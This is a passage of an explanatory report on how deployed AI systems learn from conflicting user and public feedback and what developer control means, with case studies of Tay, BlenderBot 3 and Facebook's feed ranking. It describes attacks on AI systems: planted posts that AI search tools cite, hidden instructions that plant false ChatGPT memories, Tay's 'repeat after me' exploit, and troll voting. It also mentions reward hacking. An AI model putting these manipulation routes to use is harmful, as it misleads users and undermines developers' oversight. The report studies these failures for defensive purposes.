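# Control over deployed AI systems that learn from conflicting user and public feedback

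## How deployed systems learn from feedback, and what it means to control them

Many AI systems keep changing after release. Recommender systems, which choose and order the posts, videos or products each person sees, adjust to clicks and viewing time. Developers retrain chatbots on users' ratings, connect them to search engines that retrieve what the public has written, and rewrite their instructions when people complain. In the broad sense, feedback is any reaction that ends up changing a system, such as a vote, click, survey answer, reply, public post or complaint.

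These reactions often conflict. One user may reward a flattering answer that another marks down. Someone may watch a video for an hour and later regret it, and a reply that pleases the person who asked for it may be unfair to someone else. The developer has to use this feedback to make one system, or a few versions of it, and usually has its own view of how the system should behave. Whether the developer still decides that behavior depends partly on how the feedback enters the system.

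### Four routes from a reaction to a changed system

**Retraining on votes or clicks.** A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and retraining changes them so that outputs people reacted well to become more likely. Recommender systems do this fastest. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that keeps training after release. The software logs each click or like, matches it with a record of what the user was looking at, and sends the pair to a training machine as a new example. Every few minutes, the training machines update the machines that serve users, sending only the parameters changed by recent activity because the whole model is several terabytes.

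Commercial pressure favours even shorter delays. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites industry findings that a delay of more than five minutes measurably reduces engagement (clicks, watch time and other recorded activity). Its design trains the model on the machines that serve recommendations and brings the delay under a second.

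Undoing such learning is difficult. Monolith saves a copy of its training parameters once a day to recover from machine failures, and Liu and colleagues found the resulting loss of a day's updates tolerable. If a developer restored a copy because of bad behaviour, the same users would go on clicking the same things, and the system would probably relearn the behaviour unless the developer also changed what the training rewards.

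Language models have mostly changed more slowly. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which a developer trains a model and releases it in a fixed form that doesn't learn from use. Reactions to one version can still shape the next, and OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, can release a version of its Composer model trained on users' responses as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

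Systems can learn from users' replies as well as their votes. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which may reveal that the previous answer was wrong or ignored an instruction. It compares the model's original answer with what the model would have produced had it already seen that message, and trains on the difference. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message can justify several changes, each suited to different tasks, or no lasting change at all. For example, a user's request for a shorter email doesn't justify shortening the answers to everyone's medical questions.

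**Public text.** Many chatbots search the web before answering and place the results in the model's context, the text it processes while composing a reply. The people who wrote those pages can therefore affect the answer without any retraining. They are third parties, people who affect or judge a system without being the user it is serving. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a test in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it from ordinary accounts. Eight of ten AI search tools cited the posts within seven days. The researchers also paid a vendor $14 to spread an invented research topic across five platforms. The vendor took 28 minutes, and one tool cited a page within the hour. Because this was a single purchase, it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

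The effect varied widely by tool and subject. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* reports that once each tool had begun citing the posts, Grok linked to a post in 30 of 32 answers and ChatGPT in 7 of 20. Fewer answers repeated the false details the researchers had planted, 53% of Grok's and none of Perplexity's. None of the four English-language tools cited the researchers' posts about an invented keyboard.

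Outside the laboratory, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Futurism reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not. NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested better-known falsehoods, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked these stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The keyboard counts against the explanation that planted text works wherever nobody else has written about the subject, since nobody else had written about the keyboard either.

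Replies on social networks bring in public text more directly. Users of X can call up Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in the middle of a conversation. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 such requests and found that 79.8% were replies within existing threads, where other people's posts already frame the question. Finding the post that caused a problem is harder than ending its influence. The developer can block the page or the writer can delete the post, and either works unless someone has already collected the post as training data.

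**Stored memory.** Some chatbots save notes about a user and insert them into that user's later conversations. A note affects only that user, starting with the next conversation. Someone other than the user can also cause a note to be saved. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger hid instructions in material that ChatGPT was asked to read, which made ChatGPT store that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Deleting the note removes its effect. But the developer's tests will normally run on accounts without that note, so the user is best placed to notice it. Where a chatbot has no such storage, a correction lasts only as long as it stays in the context, as *Different Feedback, Different Updates* notes.

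**Staff edits after complaints.** The quickest way for staff to change a system's behavior is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reprints the one xAI wrote for Grok 4. Grok's public posts could turn up in its own search results, so xAI included a line instructing the model to reject outright any of its past replies that were vulgar or inappropriate.

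An edit like that reaches all users quickly, and staff can delete it just as quickly. Restoring an older model takes longer. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the problem, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours.

### How choices become scores

Retraining needs a reward signal, a score that determines which outputs training makes more frequent. People rarely supply usable scores. They choose between answers, click thumbs up or down, or write complaints, and the developer has to convert these into numbers. Preference training means training a language model on people's judgements of its answers, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes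 the standard method, which OpenAI carried out with about 40 hired raters.

1. The raters wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs: nine answers yield 36 of them. On these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how well people would rate the answer.
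3. The chatbot then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each one, and the training shifted the chatbot towards answers with higher scores.

The second step turns comparisons into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Pairwise choice is, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), among the simplest and most common forms of feedback in RLHF. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

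$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, raters are predicted to choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. This is about 0.1 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance and about 2.3 if it gave it 10%, so confident mistakes have the most effect on the adjustment.

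In the third step the chatbot does not simply chase the score. Leaving out an optional term that preserves skills from earlier training, the quantity that the training maximises is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the chatbot in training and $\pi_0$ the model from step 1. The second term charges the chatbot for making an answer much more probable than the starting model did, and $\beta$ sets the price. The charge is there because the reward model only approximates the raters. Push hard enough on an approximation and the training finds answers that score well and that nobody would like, a form of reward hacking: earning a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

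Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had mostly captured the preferences of their raters and of the researchers who instructed the raters.

Developers add more signals for a product in public use. OpenAI checks, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like it. In the simplest version, the total is a weighted sum of these signals, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$, so it depends heavily on the weights. Adding a signal for user approval shrinks every other signal's share of the total, even if the other weights stay the same.

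### Who disagrees with whom

**Conflict between users.** Even selected raters with the same instructions disagree. The raters who trained Ouyang and colleagues' model agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that its researchers agreed in about 60% of cases when picking the best of four texts. More data averages out the disagreement that comes from carelessness, but only measures more precisely the disagreement that comes from people wanting different things.

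A click or a thumbs rating records a user's reaction in the moment, which may differ from what the same user thinks later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* conceded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But long-term satisfaction becomes known late and is hard to trace to one answer. Recommender engineers face a milder version of this problem. A shopper may buy an item days after seeing it, so Liu and colleagues keep the record of what the shopper saw on disk until the purchase comes in. A user who regrets a wasted evening usually produces no event that a system could match to what it showed them.

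**Users and third parties.** *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems whose decisions affect several people at once. Its test cases include human preferences about kidney allocation and charitable food distribution, where one person's preferred rule can leave someone else much worse off. The imbalance is greater in an ordinary chatbot product, because the people who rate an answer are the people who asked for it. A person whom the answer insults, or a publisher whose work it copies, can't rate it and has to complain in public, to a regulator or in court.

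Some users want help that the developer has decided to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, then told raters in the final evaluation to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They left reconciling these priorities to future work.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured this last conflict in reward models. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpful answers and half reward harmless ones. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and counted how often each model scored the rule-breaking answer above the safe one. The model trained only on the helpful half did so for 52.4% of the prompts. The model trained only on the harmless half did so for 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at identifying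 the more helpful of two ordinary answers. A third model was trained on both halves without being given the instruction behind each comparison, although the developer had that information. It scored the rule-breaking answer higher for 25.1% of the prompts.

### What happens when a developer pools the votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. It may be the rater's income, a passing mood or the instruction the rater was following.

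Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways. 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. The developer compares every pair equally often and records only which answer won. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 0.7. C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, for an average of 0.2. A reward model fitted to these results with the Bradley–Terry formula, with A's score fixed at 0, gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. It ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both other answers.

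| Pair | Raters' choices | Prediction of the fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A against C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B against C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The model gets the A–B contest backwards because one score per answer cannot reproduce all three results. In the best fit, each answer's predicted wins add up to the same total as its actual wins. A's predicted win rates, 0.42 and 0.78, sum to 1.2, as do its actual rates, 0.6 and 0.6. An answer with more total wins therefore always gets a higher score, regardless of which answers it beat. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result that, with hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate over all the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule that awards candidates points for their place on each ballot.

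If the developer now removes C, which no rater ranked first, A wins the remaining contest with B by 60 to 40. This changes which answer the chatbot will learn to give, even though no rater has changed their mind.

B may have been a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last, and a developer might reasonably want the answer that offends the fewest people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) connects this tendency to favor inoffensive answers to chatbots that feel like a "safe average". The objection is that the developer got this rule with the formula rather than choosing it.

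Minorities can also lose out. Siththaranjan's team imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off customers vote against seeing information about Pell Grants, the US aid scheme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of customers, worth −1 to each, and worth +10 to each of the other 20%. The average value is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$, so including the information does more good than harm, yet it loses the vote four to one. A comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered to them. The researchers prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average value.

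Some disagreement is harmless. If the hidden influences amount to random noise that affects every answer alike, the scores still rank the answers by average value. The exact theorem also assumes that data is unlimited and that all pairs appear equally often, conditions no product meets. An and Du also relay other researchers' caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce endless answers and changes while the votes come in.

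That last difference makes matters worse for a developer who pools votes, because the answers being compared usually come from the developer's own models. Each new version changes the set of candidates, and the example shows that this set can decide the winner. The average score can then rise even though a majority, or a badly affected minority, gets answers it likes less. Raters who understand the rule may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

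Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that can detect some of these conflicts. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number, and a wide range flags an answer on which people disagree or instructions conflict. On the mixed Anthropic data, one version of their reward model scored the rule-breaking answer higher 32.1% of the time when it used average scores. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut that to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary requests. Developers can use the method to find a conflict, but they still have to decide who should prevail.

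### What developer control consists of

Developer control is the ability to set a system's aim, predict how an update will change the system, notice unwanted changes, and undo them.

Setting the aim means choosing the reward signals, their weights and the written instructions. A company that trains on clicks has set an aim even if nobody wrote it down. Foreseeing the effects of a change depends on tests before release. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks, and small A/B tests, in which the company gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares their reactions. Noticing problems after release takes the same kind of checking, and conflicting feedback makes it harder because an average can hold steady while one group's answers get worse. Undoing a change can be as simple as deleting a line of instruction, or it can require a rollback, which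 replaces the released version with an earlier one.

None of these is a measure of how much the system changes. In one ByteDance recommender, Yu and colleagues found that users' activity altered more than 10% of the parameters in the model's largest component within ten minutes. If the company wanted recommendations to follow people's latest interests, and can detect and reverse bad changes, then even changes this large are the system working as intended. In the case of the planted posts bought for $14, the model's parameters did not change at all, but a stranger still determined its answers about a subject, in a way its developer presumably had not meant to allow.

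User influence on a system is not evidence that the company running it has lost control. Nor does having control show that the system behaves well. For example, a company that knows its users regret what they click on, and keeps training on clicks, still controls its system, even though the system serves those users badly.

A developer can also keep some of the four abilities while giving up others. *Position* (2026) argues that systems which receive a reward signal after release should learn from it continually, and that relying on people to decide when and how to update leaves "performance on the table indefinitely". A developer who took this advice would still set the aim through the reward, but would no longer examine each update before it reached users. The developer would have to rely on monitoring and rollback to deal with whatever the aim had failed to specify. At Cursor, Jackson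 and colleagues still run every candidate version through a set of tests before release, which catches the faults that somebody thought to test for.

Rollback is also limited because it restores the earlier model without undoing the ways people have adapted to the newer one. Publishers who have rewritten their headlines to suit a ranking formula do not change them back immediately, and users who have grown attached to the withdrawn version may demand its return.

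## Hostile users: Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users turning a system against its developer. Microsoft released it on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had publicly praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Reporters saw those posts directly, but there is much weaker evidence for the usual explanation that Tay learned to say such things from hostile users.

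### Tay's sixteen hours

Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman and chatted with people on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and called it research on conversation. According to Tay's website, quoted by Snopes (2016), its main data source was anonymized public data. The developers added material from improvisational comedians. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that they also wrote replies in advance for some political subjects, including the death of Eric Garner after New York police put him in a chokehold. Walker (2016) reports that on launch day one of the developers told BuzzFeed that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it.

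Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a software developer's blog, reconstructs a timeline from saved posts but doesn't give a time zone. At 11:00 a.m. someone started a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For nearly six hours they baited Tay more or less at random. Some of the replies amused them, but the blogger found no sign that they understood how Tay worked or that they had corrupted it. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay, if told "repeat after me", would post whatever the user gave it. Five minutes later someone posted instructions and an example on 4chan.

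Tay signed off at 9:20 p.m., according to The Seattle Globalist. That is presumably Seattle time, since eWeek puts the last tweet just after midnight, which would fit Eastern time. If the blogger's times are also in US time zones, the command had been public for between four and a half and seven and a half hours by then. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute.

Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets. Observers suspected that its staff were also editing Tay's replies, because several answers about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, were almost identical. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) describes how some users protested against the interference under the hashtag #JusticeForTay. So even that day, some users wanted Microsoft to correct Tay while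 others wanted it to leave Tay alone.

On Thursday Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". A day later the Microsoft executive Peter Lee apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built in filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay, but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack. The Washington Post noted, in an article preserved in the AI Incident Database, that Lee didn't explain what the team had overlooked.

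Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. On March 30 the company brought it back by accident during testing. Tay posted about smoking marijuana in front of the police, then got stuck telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. These posts filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and later released a different chatbot, Zo.

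### Did Tay learn from its users?

The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest copied what users had told it to repeat. It's hard to know how many, because trolls shared screenshots that could leave out the user's request.

Other offensive posts did not follow such a request. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said it was made up. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) also mentions insults aimed at a prominent female game developer. Tay captioned pictures too, and it put "swag alert" on a photo of a Nazi leader. It had only a few phrases for photos of faces, so a user could get a bad caption just by choosing the right photo.

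In the popular account, Tay also learned from the phrases it repeated. Rivas and colleagues write that it worked them into its own vocabulary. Another report in the AI Incident Database says that Tay "internalized" the trolls' language and cites the Gervais reply as an example, but doesn't trace that reply to anything a troll had taught Tay. The blog Exploring Possibility Space read the reply as an ordinary mistake by a text generator that had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism in a large body of writing. The blogger at first believed that Tay reused the phrases it repeated, but searched for examples, found none and withdrew the claim.

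Rivas and colleagues also write that Tay went within minutes from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody. The two tweets they reprint are more than twelve hours apart and reply to different people. The tweets show that Tay could produce both kinds of reply, but they don't establish that one turned into the other.

A rival explanation is that the problem predated the launch. The machine-learning blogger Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that the training data was already toxic and that many of the replies that drew attention were near-exact copies of older tweets. One apparently witty answer duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. Smerity thought Tay might not have learned anything after its release. The copied tweets are good evidence of where some replies came from, but they don't rule out that Tay was also storing new material. MIT Technology Review (2016) described a system designed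 to record users' words, cut them up and reassemble them in its replies and tweets. The article doubted that "learning" was the right word for this, but such a system could have passed one user's words to another on the same day.

Microsoft could settle the question, but it declined to tell NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016). *Repeat After Me*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, concluded that users had found a back door and had not changed Tay's character. That fits the worst tweets better than the popular account does, but it doesn't explain the unprompted ones. It is also unclear how the command got there. Exploring Possibility Space guessed that a programmer had added it for testing and that nobody had removed it before release.

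If that guess is right, Microsoft could have fixed Tay's worst behavior by removing a feature. Developers of a chatbot that does learn from the public need a way to choose which users it learns from, a problem Meta's researchers worked on six years later.

### BlenderBot 3 and its voters

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022 as a research project. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and keep notes on a conversation. The site was open to adults in the United States who agreed to let Meta publish their conversations with identifying details removed. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the data.

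Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the site asked for a reason: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot then apologized and sometimes asked what it should have done better. The researchers cited Tay as a warning that some of this feedback would be hostile. They added a separate safety classifier, a model trained to recognize offensive text, to check both the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

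Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had voted on fewer than one in twenty of the bot's messages, with likes and dislikes about equally common. The researchers counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 60,128 conversations, or 26%, were adversarial. They also give a rounder figure of 30% of participants. They call the cutoff "relatively arbitrary", and it is low, since two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (23 messages).

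To check whether the votes were reliable, the researchers had three paid crowdworkers judge thousands of the same messages and took the majority view. The table gives the share of the bot's messages that the crowdworkers called good.

| The user's reaction | Ordinary conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the message | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Did not vote | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked it nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
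| Marked it inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

People in hostile conversations voted surprisingly honestly. Their likes were a little less informative than other people's, but the crowdworkers agreed with their complaints about nonsense and irrelevance slightly more often than with other people's. Someone may insult a chatbot for fun and still correctly flag a bad answer, so a developer who threw out every vote from a rude user would lose a lot of useful feedback.

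The table also shows how noisy sincere votes are. In ordinary conversations, the crowdworkers thought that more than half of the messages marked nonsensical were fine, a disagreement that filtering out trolls will not remove.

### Telling helpers from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to find users who give dishonest feedback. Nobody knows for certain which real users are lying, so the researchers simulated users instead. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labeled safe or unsafe and divided them among the simulated users, about ten each. Half of the users were "helpers", who kept the correct labels, and half were "trolls", who reversed 80% of theirs in the main experiment. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 others with reliable labels.

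Their best method judges each label in the light of the user's whole record:

1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and have it predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen.
2. For each user, work out how often the predictions contradict the user's labels. If the share is above a set limit, discard everything from that user.
3. For the remaining users, discard only the individual labels that the predictions contradict.
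4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

If the predictions contradict one of a user's ten labels, the user or the model may be wrong, but if they contradict eight, the user is probably a troll and the other two labels are suspect too. The table gives the classifier's error rates, which count mistakes on safe and unsafe messages equally.

| Training data | Helpers only | Half trolls, reversing 80% of labels | Half trolls, passing off subtle abuse as safe |
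|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all bad labels perfectly | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, dropping both closed most of the gap between doing nothing and perfect removal. The last column covers "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only abusive messages that were hard to recognize and marked every one of them safe. Against these trolls, all three filters made the classifier worse than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the models had no correctly labeled messages of that kind to learn from.

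The filter also removes honest feedback. Against ordinary trolls, only 54% of the labels that the best method removed were wrong. This did little harm in an experiment where every message had a correct label and the classifier only needed enough correct labels to learn from. But the method treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of bad faith. In a live product, it could mistake a minority of users who sincerely want something different for trolls, such as the students who need information about Pell Grants in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example.

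Ju and colleagues then tried the idea on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Considering a person's other messages again helped identify the bad ones. However, the test was about finding rude or useless messages, and the researchers had no votes to check. The result supports the idea that trolls are repeat offenders, but doesn't show that the method catches dishonest voting by real users.

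### How much the filtering helped

For BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on good-or-bad ratings and tested it on messages that all three crowdworkers had rated the same way. The model was right 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 votes from the public. Removing users whose votes too often contradicted the model's predictions raised that to 82.0%. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker judgments instead gave 88.8%, and combining those with the filtered votes gave 89.2%.

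The filter gained 1.3 percentage points, far less than in the simulation, probably because the simulation had far more dishonest labels than the real votes did. The advantage of the paid judgments should also be given less weight, because other crowdworkers' judgments set the standard of correctness. A model trained on the public's preferences might have done better if the public had judged the test.

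The researchers then used their reward model to label the bot's past messages, and trained the chatbot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They also discarded positive examples from users who had written unsafe messages. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. In 957 conversations on the public site, users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked slightly fewer.

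These figures measure the whole training method, including the paid judgments and extra safety data, so they don't isolate the filter's effect. Experiments on a smaller version, with 3 billion parameters, better show what each part contributed. The reward model scored 83.3% of that version's replies as good before the new training. Training directly on the public's votes raised this to 85.1%. Using the same votes to train a reward model, which could then label every message, raised it to 89.5%, close to the 90.4% that the researchers got by adding the paid judgments and safety data. Training the bot to imitate what users had typed, which is how people believe Tay learned, lowered the score to 79.0%.

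Votes did less for safety. In the most hostile conversations, the small model gave safe replies 64.2% of the time before the training on good and bad messages and 59.8% afterward. Safety improved when the researchers used examples they had built themselves, in which the bot politely changed the subject. When every example used the same sentence, safety rose to 99.4%, but the bot produced that sentence so often that only 39.7% of its replies scored as good. The researchers then varied the wording and added examples of harmless conversations where the bot should not change the subject. Safety stayed above 99% and the quality score returned to about 90%. Their own classifier scored safety, so the exact figures may overstate how well the method worked. The developer still chose what the bot should do when provoked, without getting that choice from users' votes.

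### Why Meta did not let BlenderBot learn live

Shuster and colleagues decided before the launch to train the model in "successive large batches" and not to update the running model from conversations. They expected some users to teach it falsehoods or abuse, and admitted that their methods for catching such users would be imperfect. They therefore would not put a retrained model on the site until they had studied how the new data affected its safety.

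Delaying training also makes the filter work better, because it needs several votes from a person before it can assess that person's record. It compares those votes with predictions from models trained on everyone else's data. If the system learned from each vote immediately, a troll's first votes would take effect before there was a record to check.

This process was slow. The paper on BlenderBot 3x appeared in June 2023, ten months after BlenderBot 3 launched. A company competing for customers might not wait that long, or pay crowdworkers to judge tens of thousands of messages.

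### Which parts of control failed, and which held

Microsoft first failed to foresee how hostile users would treat Tay. The company had tested Tay, and its similar Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had held some 40 million conversations without major trouble, but those users hadn't behaved like the ones on 4chan. Noticing the problem was difficult because nobody can read 100 tweets a minute as they appear. Microsoft could undo some of the damage by switching Tay off and deleting tweets, but it couldn't recall the screenshots. Restoring that morning's version would have erased anything Tay had learned during the day but left the repeat command in place. Microsoft had set the aim by deciding what Tay should be like, but for several hours the command let strangers overrule that decision in individual tweets.

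Meta misjudged its users as well. A small advertising trial before the launch had drawn far less hostility than the public release, which brought many conversations about divisive politics and about Meta and its chief executive. Xu and colleagues attributed much of the change to press coverage and social media. The misjudgment did less harm because Meta stored the hostile conversations instead of automatically training the model on them. The researchers could examine them, decide what to use, compare the retrained chatbot with the old one, and keep the old version if the new one was worse. They therefore kept the ability to notice and undo a bad update, and much of their ability to foresee one.

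Batch training gave less protection within a single conversation. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of BlenderBot 3's replies inappropriate in hostile conversations, four times the rate in ordinary ones. Batch training also wouldn't have stopped users from exploiting Tay's "repeat after me" command, which worked without any training. Preventing that kind of attack requires checking each reply before it appears.

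### Does the weakness persist?

Tay and BlenderBot 3 are no longer running, and chatbots have improved a lot since. Most released models have fixed parameters, so a crowd usually can't change them in an afternoon. But a crowd can still affect what a chatbot posts in public, as Grok's offensive posts in July 2025 showed. Researchers also reported in 2025 that a single ordinary user's votes can alter what a language model tells everyone else.

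Filtering makes manipulation harder but does not prevent it, and theorems on strategic voting give little hope of a rule that nobody can exploit. A filter like Meta's needs enough honest votes to compare with a suspicious one, and retraining every few hours, as Cursor can, leaves less time to collect them. When retraining is repeated, each round's model may also help determine whose votes count in the next. Ju and colleagues did not test whether mistakes would then correct themselves or build up.

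## Facebook's feed: changing the weight of comments and reactions

Publishers and political parties can influence a recommender system by posting whatever gets the strongest reaction from their readers. This requires no dishonesty, unlike the feedback trolls give to mislead a chatbot. Facebook ran into this problem after January 2018, when it changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed, the personalized list that users see when they open the site. The company said it wanted more conversation between friends. A little over a year later, European political parties told Facebook's researchers that the change had pushed them into attacking one another.

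### Why Facebook changed the ranking

Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. Posts from publishers and businesses would reach fewer people, especially if nobody commented on them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that talking to other people was better for users' well-being than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

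The company also had a commercial motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. People were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

Facebook built the first version of its new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) describes how staff asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which interactions they found meaningful. Staff also used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got more likes or comments. The weights therefore reflected both what people said they valued and what would keep them posting, and these did not always match. Many respondents cared little about having their posts reshared, but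 a reshare with a few words added got the highest weight.

### Scoring two posts

These were the weights for the first half of 2018, as Metz reports them:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant at least five different words or word fragments, or a photo or video in a message or reshare. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different points for invitations but agree on the rest.

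Suppose someone posts a photo of a new puppy and only friends respond. Someone else posts an article about a local school dispute, and strangers argue over it. Suppose also that the multiplier for friends is 1.

| | Puppy photo | School dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 (100 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 10 love (50 points) | 40 angry (200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 10 (50 points) |
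| Significant comments | 4 (120 points) | 30 (900 points) |
| Total | 270 | 1,170 |
| Multiplier | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Score** | **270** | **351** |

The dispute scores higher, although the photo got five times as many likes and more responses overall. Most of the dispute's points come from comments, and a long insult adds as many points as a long message of congratulations.

To rank a post, Facebook had to estimate these reactions before they happened. In simplified form, a post's score for a particular user was

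$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k,$$

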